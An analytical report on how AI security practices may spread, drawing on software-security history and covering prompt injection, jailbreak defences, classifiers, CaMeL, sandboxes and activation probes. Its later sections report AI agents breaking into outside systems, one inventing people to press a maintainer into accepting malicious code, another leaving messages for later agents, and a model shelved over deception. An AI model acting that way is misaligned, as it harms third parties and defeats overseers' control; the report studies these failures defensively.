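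Reported flaws fell sharply from Windows 2000 Server to Windows Server 2003. Microsoft issued 40 bulletins rated critical or important in the first 320 days of sales for the older product and nine for the newer one, a drop of 78%. In a later interview, Microsoft said critical or important vulnerabilities had dropped by 63% over the first year. eWeek's totals of 62 and 24 bulletins give a drop of 61%.

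These figures come from Microsoft, whose policy they are meant to justify, and counting bulletins is a poor way to measure vulnerabilities. Microsoft began publishing bulletins monthly in October 2003, and one in April 2004 covered 14 vulnerabilities. Windows Server 2003 also had more features turned off by default, which made some flaws less serious without removing them. But more people were probably looking for flaws in Windows by 2003, which makes the improvement more impressive. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it was too early for conclusive claims.

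Several pressures combined to cause this change. The worms were public, customers could move to other web servers, and Gates could order thousands of people to change how they worked. New technical arguments for inspection played little part, since the case for it was already 30 years old.

### Disclosure deadlines and bounties

A software company could once ignore a private report of a flaw with few consequences. Researchers responded by publishing the details, often on the mailing list Bugtraq, which began in 1993. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for such reports, adopted a policy of publishing after 45 days. In 2014 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, began giving companies 90 days before publishing.

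Disclosure deadlines seem to have made companies fix flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated in 2010 that disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, gave researchers a reason to report a flaw rather than sell it to attackers. Netscape started one in 1995, but Microsoft resisted offering one until 2013.

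AI developers adopted bounties much sooner than software makers did. OpenAI started a programme in 2023, though it initially excluded jailbreaks. By 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic were offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock. It also described work with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, whereas Microsoft had no formal severity scale when it released Windows 2000.

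Disclosure deadlines are harder to apply to AI. They depend on the company being able to repair the flaw, but an AI developer can often block one wording of a jailbreak without removing the underlying weakness. Researchers also have less independence. In 2003 anyone who bought Windows could analyze it on their own computer, but someone testing a hosted model needs an account that the developer can close.

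### Law and liability

New safety laws usually follow visible accidents. *Assurance and Sustainability* traces American air-safety regulation back to a 1931 crash that killed the country's most famous football coach. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins, cause about as many deaths as cars, but there has been far less pressure to regulate them. The deaths are scattered among hospitals, many go unnoticed, and hospitals tend to blame the nurse. The book adds that people react much more strongly to deliberate harm. If AI follows this pattern, break-ins by AI agents will produce rules sooner than small, scattered errors, even if the errors do more damage in total.

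In 2024, the EU adopted its Cyber Resilience Act, the first broad law on the security of software products. That was 23 years after Code Red, whereas the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, took effect less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Law | Main duties | Applies from | First report of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Sell products without known exploitable flaws and fix flaws for a support period, normally at least five years | Reporting: 11 September 2026. Other main duties: 11 December 2027 | Within 24 hours |
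| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models with simulated attacks, reduce large-scale risks and secure the model | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under a voluntary code |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 1 January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

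The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, so it does not apply to a chatbot that people use only through a website. The two AI laws do cover hosted models, but they leave the choice of methods mostly to the developer, and neither requires anyone to examine weights or activations. *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit both laws and presents its older, voluntary rules as going beyond the law in some situations.

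American law gives producers less guidance. Choi's *NIST's Software Un-Standards* examines the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose advice many people hope courts will use to decide whether a company was careless. In its first decade of writing federal computing standards, NIST spent nearly four-fifths of its budget for that work on 27 standards, mostly about simple matters such as magnetic tape and county codes. It has since withdrawn nearly all the standards in that series. Its newer frameworks for cybersecurity and AI are voluntary and lack concrete measures. Even so, a 2018 Ohio law protects businesses from data-breach lawsuits if they follow an approved framework such as NIST's. Choi doubts that software has any single standard of reasonable care. Without one, it is hard to predict how much a negligence suit will cost a developer, and so how much money better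 security would save.

Consumer-protection law has had a more direct effect. In August 2002, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Microsoft of making false claims about the security of Passport, its website login system. The settlement required Microsoft to run a comprehensive security programme and have it independently assessed every two years for 20 years. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same month, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

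Such cases make failures more expensive for the developer, but they may not improve security. A company accused of deception can respond by promising less. The states' complaints are mostly about harmful conversations rather than attacks on models, so age checks and better handling of conversations about suicide would address many of them.

A new EU product liability law comes closer to changing vendors' incentives. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the producer was careless, even if they never bought the product. But businesses cannot claim for their own losses, so producers would still not be liable for much of the damage from a typical cyberattack.

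### Insurers and customers

Insurers have a direct interest in preventing losses. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, American insurers set up a joint testing laboratory in 1894 because they worried about fires from electric lights. Around 2021, ransomware losses led many cyber insurers to require customers to use a second login step besides a password.

Some insurers have preferred to avoid AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer can demand a particular defence only if it knows roughly how much it reduces losses. Anderson and Moore list metrics among the unsolved problems in the economics of security, and there is even less data on losses from AI than from software. For the next few years, insurers are therefore more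 likely to exclude AI risks or charge more for them than to require activation probes.

Customers want safe models, but they also want capable models soon and with few interruptions. OpenAI warned before releasing GPT-6 Astra that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Some tasks would wait for the user to approve an action, and others would end. Ross Anderson described this drawback in 2001, when he wrote that mandatory security would make a platform less attractive to developers.

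### OpenAI's release rules and GPT-6.1 Astra

AI developers have also had public failures. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. It then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring, and it held back some larger training runs for longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

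This partly resembles Microsoft's response to the worms, since in both cases a public failure led the company to stop work and change its procedures. But Microsoft was protecting its products from outsiders, while OpenAI also wanted protection from unauthorised actions by its own models, including during development, when no customer or criminal is involved. That motive has little parallel in software, so it counts against CAUSE.

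The clearest test of OpenAI's rules came on 28 September 2026, when the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) presented the decision as the latest step in the company's effort to slow the pace of AI development.

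No regulator seems to have ordered the scrapping of Astra 6.1. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points out that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Investors also showed signs of reacting badly to safety concerns. A company that cared only about the next month's sales would probably have released the model or found a quieter way to postpone it.

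The delay was short, though. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions, and it announced a successor in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the shelved model's planned debut. Windows Server 2003, by contrast, was delayed by nine months. OpenAI has shown that it will give up a few weeks of sales, but a rule that delayed a release by most of a year while a rival took its customers would be much harder to keep.

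OpenAI's rules allow for that possibility. Under a clause added in 2025 and quoted by AiNews, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. The clause still makes the company's restraint depend partly on its least careful serious competitor, as in the example of the vendor that loses $6 million to a rival.

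A careful developer also has a commercial reason to want regulation. If every developer has to accept the same delay, none loses customers by being careful. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. A developer sincerely concerned about safety would ask for the same rules, so the request is weak evidence of OpenAI's motive.

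Voluntary rules also leave developers to assess their own products. On 1 September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date". In one set of OpenAI's tests, an earlier model tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Four weeks later, as Jackson recounts, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. The tests were different, so both results could be accurate, but a customer has no easy way to know which better predicts the model's behaviour in their own company, and OpenAI may not know either.

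### Differences that would speed adoption

The most important difference is that a few companies run the leading models on computers they control. The developer of a hosted model can protect every user on the day it adds a defence, without waiting for customers to install a new version. In April 2003, MCPmag's *Viewpoint* predicted that Microsoft's safer server systems would need several years to make up even half of those in use, and personal computers a few years more. In the vendor's calculation, if only a quarter of customers install the protected version in the first year, the saving falls from $13 million to about $3.25 million, which is less than the cost of the defence.

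The small number of companies also matters. Jackson lists five leading American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. If these are the major producers, a practice becomes standard when three of them adopt it. Parameterised queries, which depended on countless website programmers, took about 22 years to become standard, while defences that Microsoft alone could switch on often took six or seven. Microsoft's defences are the better guide for hosted models, but even they may overestimate how long adoption will take, because Microsoft still had to wait for customers to install the new version.

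The developer of a hosted model can also remove a defence from every user in a day, perhaps without anyone outside noticing. By contrast, a Windows program compiled with stack canaries keeps them until someone recompiles it. A monitor on a hosted model keeps costing money and annoys some customers, and OpenAI plans to keep adjusting its safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Forecasters should therefore say how long a practice has to last before it counts as standard.

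An AI developer is also one of the first potential victims of its own agents. The agents work on its computers during training and research, so a break-in or destroyed files can harm it directly. This risk gives AI developers a strong reason to adopt monitoring and sandboxing early. Software makers seldom faced such losses from an unfinished product.

### Differences that would slow it

Outsiders usually cannot examine a hosted model's weights, so they can't steadily publish the kind of findings that embarrassed software companies into fixing their code. They can publish jailbreaks, which push the developer to improve its filters and refusals, but a developer that neglects internal inspection faces much less public pressure because few people could tell.

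Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, solve that problem, but their developers can't recall them. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the company's planned open model in July 2025 for more safety tests, he explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). Microsoft also depended on customers to install Windows patches, but most of them wanted to be protected. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version or turn on a monitor. A security practice could therefore become standard for hosted models within a few years but never for open ones.

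Developers also have less incentive to prevent harm that falls on third parties, above all in the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most of the victims would probably not be OpenAI's customers. Even a law that made the developer pay for all the damage would only partly help, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Defences against such events depend mainly on rules imposed in advance or on what the company's leaders believe about the danger.

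These pressures favour monitoring and sandboxing over internal inspection. An agent that breaks into another company's network produces headlines, a report to a regulator and possibly a lawsuit, and the obvious remedies are to watch it more closely and restrict what it can reach. Microsoft made static analysis mandatory once executives wanted fewer security bulletins, because it found flaws that would otherwise have led to them. Inspection of AI models is likely to spread fastest where it similarly reduces a problem the developer already has. OpenAI's use of activation classifiers to detect cyber misuse, introduced with GPT-5.6, fits this pattern. Developers face much less commercial pressure to adopt methods that mainly help researchers understand a model.

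## How far AI security has come in input testing, monitoring and sandboxing

People were manipulating the inputs of learned systems long before modern chatbots. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering as a game in which the spammer adapts to what the filter has learned. A simple filter learns a weight for each word from past mail and scores a message by adding up the weights of its words. Suppose "prize" counts 3, "claim" counts 2, and the filter blocks any message that scores 4 or more. A message with both words scores 5 and is blocked. If the spammer adds two words that are common in legitimate mail and count −1 each, the score drops to 3 and the message gets through with its offer unchanged.

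In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make a neural network misclassify an image. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation a year later. A simple classifier might multiply each of an image's roughly 150,000 colour values by a weight and add up the results. If the weights average 0.01 in size, changing one value by 0.004, about one step of brightness, moves the score by only 0.00004. Changing every value by that amount, each in the right direction, moves the score by 6, which could easily be enough to change the answer. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes in a similar way.

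Prompt injection is an attack that inserts an outsider's text among a model's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named it in September 2022 because he saw a resemblance to SQL injection.

Until 2023, people mostly found jailbreaks by hand. That July, Zou and colleagues published a program that searched for strings of characters that made a model more likely to comply with a forbidden request. The search used the weights of open models, but many of the strings also worked on hosted models whose weights the researchers had never seen, apparently because models trained in similar ways share weaknesses. This attack is hard to place in the three-stage claim because the attacker inspects one model to attack another as a black box.

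### Defences against a persistent attacker

Published defences have held up poorly when attackers could adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had largely used fixed sets of attacks. The researchers instead tuned automated searches to each defence and also recruited human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

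Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The much lower result for 100 attempts suggests that some of the test scenarios resisted nearly every attack. Newer models may well do better, but a success rate of a few per cent is still a serious problem for an agent that reads thousands of messages from strangers.

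### Text monitoring

Developers usually monitor a chatbot by having smaller models, called classifiers, read the conversation. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) gives unusually complete figures for such a system, which Anthropic built mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

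For a service with 10 million conversations a day, 0.38 percentage points would mean 38,000 extra refusals daily. Anthropic also invited the public to attack a version of the system in February 2025. Four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A successor in January 2026 reduced the refusals and the computation required, partly by adding activation probes.

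Agents need a different kind of monitoring because the harm may lie in what they do rather than what they write. A developer can log each command an agent runs and each website it contacts, and have another model review the log. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models, warns that many such techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Measured catch rates also depend heavily on the test. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed anywhere from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

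Logs are also of little use until someone reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by later searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found the fourth case in August 2026, about seven months after it happened.

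Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious as the four. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to do Claude's part of the search.

### An email assistant reads a hostile message

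Containment is meant for the attacks that monitoring misses. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, gives the example of an email assistant that receives a message from a stranger. The message contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive emails and forward them to the attacker.

The attack works only if the assistant can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. Practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops the theft. For example, the owner could allow the assistant to write only to approved addresses, but it would then be much less useful because it couldn't answer new correspondents.

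CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, leaves the assistant all three abilities but separates the plan from the untrusted text. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's latest email and send the summary to a colleague, Priya. In simplified form, the assistant's plan is a short program:

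```python
message = inbox.latest(sender="supplier")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", message)
email.send(to="priya@example.com", body=summary)
```

1. A privileged model writes the program after reading only the user's request. It has not seen the supplier's email, so hidden text in the email cannot affect the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and fetches the email. It labels the email with its source and with who may read it.
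3. A quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary. It may follow the hidden text, but it has no tools, so all it can do is write a bad summary.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with its labels. The privileged model can refer to it by name but never reads it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against the security rules. The user chose Priya as the recipient, and she is allowed to read the email, so the summary goes out.

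The labels matter more if the user says, "Send our contract to the address in this email." The plan is what the user wanted, but a stranger supplied the address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models may not stop this kind of attack, because the attacker changes the data and not the plan. Labels let the interpreter trace the address to an untrusted email and block a confidential contract from being sent there.

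CaMeL resembles the parameterised query that solved SQL injection, since both fix the structure of a command before untrusted text enters it. But neither makes the text itself trustworthy, so a hostile email could still produce a summary that tells an employee to approve a fraudulent payment. The employee might believe the summary because it came from a colleague's AI assistant.

### What the separation costs

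*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes the strong results reported for CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted prompt injections. It adds that neither system offers a sound guarantee for agents that generate and run arbitrary code as they go.

How many tasks an assistant can still complete depends on whether it can plan before it reads untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, expect little loss for most email and calendar tasks, because a stranger's message should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. A request such as "do what my accountant asks in her last email" is much harder, because the list of actions is in the untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of the approach. It also finds labels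 difficult to use with agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. A rule can restrict who receives a contract, but the system can't apply that rule to a click until it knows what is under the cursor.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalise the idea into six design patterns. In each, untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
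|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through the data |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any data | Change what those actions send or write |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
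| Dual model | One model plans, and another without tools reads the data | Distort the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program in advance, as in CaMeL | Distort the text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

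The safest pattern is also the most restrictive. For example, a customer-service bot that can only send an order link or open a settings page hardly needs a language model. Developers most want to sell general-purpose agents, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it unlikely that such agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model.

These designs are not yet standard practice. The Frontier Model Forum lists CaMeL among new approaches. In October 2026, researchers were still working out how to apply it to teams of agents, which is the subject of *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Developers have relied more on classifiers and on limits around the agent, which leave it free to change its plan.

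### Sandboxes for coding agents

A coding agent constantly changes its plan, because it runs a program, reads the error and tries something else. Developers therefore tend to confine the whole agent. Typically, the operating system lets it change files only in the project's folder and blocks or restricts its network access.

This kind of sandbox can make the product more pleasant to use, because without it a cautious agent has to ask permission before running most commands. When Anthropic added a sandbox to its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025, it reported that the sandbox had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. Few security measures save customers time, so this one may spread faster than most.

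The strength of a sandbox depends partly on how it isolates programs from the operating system's kernel. Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the kernel, and a flaw in the code that handles these calls may let a program escape the sandbox. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured five products for running AI-written code. Three are microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. The fourth, gVisor, puts a substitute kernel between the code and the real one. The fifth, Daytona, uses a container, which separates programs from each other but shares the host machine's kernel.

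The study left each product on its default settings. It counted how many different system calls reached the host during a data-analysis job, and how many of 14 features used in known kinds of attack the confined code could reach.

| Product | Type | Different system calls reaching the host | Attack features within reach, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 41 | 5 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 7 |
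| microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 11 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 12 |

An attack on a feature may fail even if the attacker can reach it. Still, Arrakis is best on one of the two measures and worst on the other, so a buyer who relied on either alone could choose badly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine their measurements into an overall ranking. They also warn that the lack of published vulnerabilities in microsandbox's underlying engine is not a reason to trust microsandbox. Nobody runs a public fuzzing programme on that engine, so the lack of published vulnerabilities may only mean that few people have looked for them.

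The largest differences were in patching. The makers of the underlying engines usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public. The products built on those engines took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt the fixes. The worms of 2001 to 2003 likewise spread through flaws that Microsoft had already patched.

### AISI's test of July 2026

An operator can also leave a well-built sandbox open to the internet. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. But AISI had given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' classifiers against hacking.

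In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

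The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July. Its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

The virtual machines worked, and no agent tried to break out of them, but they did not keep the runs separate. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. *AI Sandboxes* proposes that a claim about a system deserves no more confidence than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. That rule fits this case because AISI had good evidence that the agents could not reach its own computers but almost none that they could not harm anyone else.

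AISI's explanations for the agents' behaviour include a faulty task description in some runs, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and the lack of any instruction to leave outsiders alone. Better instructions might not have prevented this behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

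The replays also revealed a problem for monitors that read a model's reasoning. In the runs where the tested models attacked, they considered possible harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time. When Mythos 5 did consider it, it often concluded from poor evidence that its target was simulated, and a monitor might accept that justification.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reports that AISI had since tightened internet access, added monitoring during tests and changed their design, and was resuming most of its work. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the summer's incidents in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected theirs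 to the internet, and AISI had done so deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said.

### Whether stage two followed stage one

Image classifiers hardly had a second stage. A classifier only outputs a label, so its makers had little to confine, and for years after 2013 researchers mostly tried to make the models themselves more robust.

With language models, the two stages arrived almost together. OpenAI offered developers a free classifier for harmful text in August 2022, a month before prompt injection had a name. In March 2023, four months before Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to run code in a sandbox without internet access. Developers recognized that a program that runs code on request needs confining without first going through years of attacks, and they could use existing virtual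 machines and containers.

This counts against ORDER for the first two stages. It also complicates TIMING, because confining individual applications took about 20 years to become standard in ordinary software, while AI developers adopted the finished technology within months of needing it. A forecast that assumes each borrowed practice will take as long to become standard in AI as it did in ordinary software will usually predict adoption too late.

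Adopting a sandbox is easier than deciding what it should block. By late 2026, text classifiers and some form of sandbox for code were probably standard practice among the leading developers of hosted models, but tight network limits and live monitoring of agents were not, at least during testing. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee it. The technology was available in July, since AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

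## How far inspection of model internals has come

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already run activation probes, the simplest form of internal inspection, in their commercial products, partly to catch people who want help with cyberattacks or weapons. A probe is trained to detect patterns of activations that tend to accompany harmful requests. It doesn't explain how the model works, and methods that try to are still mostly at the research stage.

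### How an activation probe works

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at each of its layers. In Beam, a large model from the company Reflection AI, each list has 5,120 numbers. A developer builds and uses a probe in four steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests, label them, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer, often near the middle.
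2. Fit the formula below, so that p is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones. The model itself does not change.
3. Choose a threshold with a separate set of examples, such as the value of p that only 1% of harmless requests exceed.
4. Compute p for each token while the model is in use. If p passes the threshold, stop the answer or send the conversation for a closer check.

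```
p = sigmoid(w·h + b) = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·h + b))
```

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The expression w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a toy model has only two activations per token, and fitting gives w = (2, −1) and b = −3. A token with activations (3, 1) has a total of 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, so p is about 0.88. A token with activations (1, 2) has a total of 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, so p is about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first token triggers an alarm.

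Probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Beam uses about 23 billion weights to process each token, and a probe of this kind would add 5,121. Anthropic reported in 2025 that such probes, with almost no extra computation, detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate text classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

### A 1% false-alarm rate when misuse is rare

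Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are attempts at serious misuse. Its probe catches 90% of those attempts and flags 1% of harmless conversations. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones each day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Blocking every flagged conversation would turn away about 10,000 innocent users a day.

The usual solution is a cascade, in which a slower text classifier reads only the conversations that the probe flags, about 1% of the traffic in this example. If the classifier clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the true ones, about 100 false alarms and 81 true ones remain. This optimistically assumes that the classifier has no special difficulty with the conversations that the probe misclassified.

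Anthropic uses a cascade of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined probes with text classifiers and cut the computation to a fortieth of their baseline classifier's. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reported that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed cascades that start with a probe.

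### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was handling long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and an attacker can put a harmful request before, after or between them. A simple probe that averaged its scores over all the tokens missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% in very long ones.

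Averaging token scores fails because the harmless text outweighs the request. If each of a request's 100 tokens scores +4 before the sigmoid, the average is +4. Adding 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −4 each lowers the average to almost −4.

Taking the highest score of any single token avoids this problem but can cause false alarms in long prompts, because a million tokens give a million chances for one. The worst probe of this type flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests slides a ten-token window through the text, takes a weighted average in each window and uses the highest result. If all weights are equal, a window inside the request in the example still averages +4, while a window with one stray token at +4 and nine at −4 averages −3.2. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts, which mattered because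 training an older design on long ones cost 22 times as much.

| Error on the test sets | Simple averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed: attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
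| Missed: attacks spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted overall error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The overall error counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. Flash has the lowest overall error in the paper's main table, although the paper at one point describes a probe as outperforming every text classifier. The selected probe's error was close to Flash's, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, but the uncertainty was wide.

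The study's findings guided Google's use of probes against cyberattacks in versions of Gemini that the public uses. But the percentages above come from test sets, and the weakest results are the most relevant to a determined attacker. Rewriting an attack as a story got it past the selected probe more than 40% of the time. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

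### A probe that follows a coding agent

A conversation with an agent can run for hours and turn harmful partway through. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (November 2026) presented a probe for Beam that carries a small running memory from token to token, so each score depends on what came before. They divided more than 50,000 conversations into passages, and a language model labelled over a million of the passages as harmful or harmless. Training on passages taught the probe to raise its score when a user makes a harmful request and lower it if the model refuses.

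The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a much larger model that read the text. For both, the researchers chose thresholds intended to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations with harm detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
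| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

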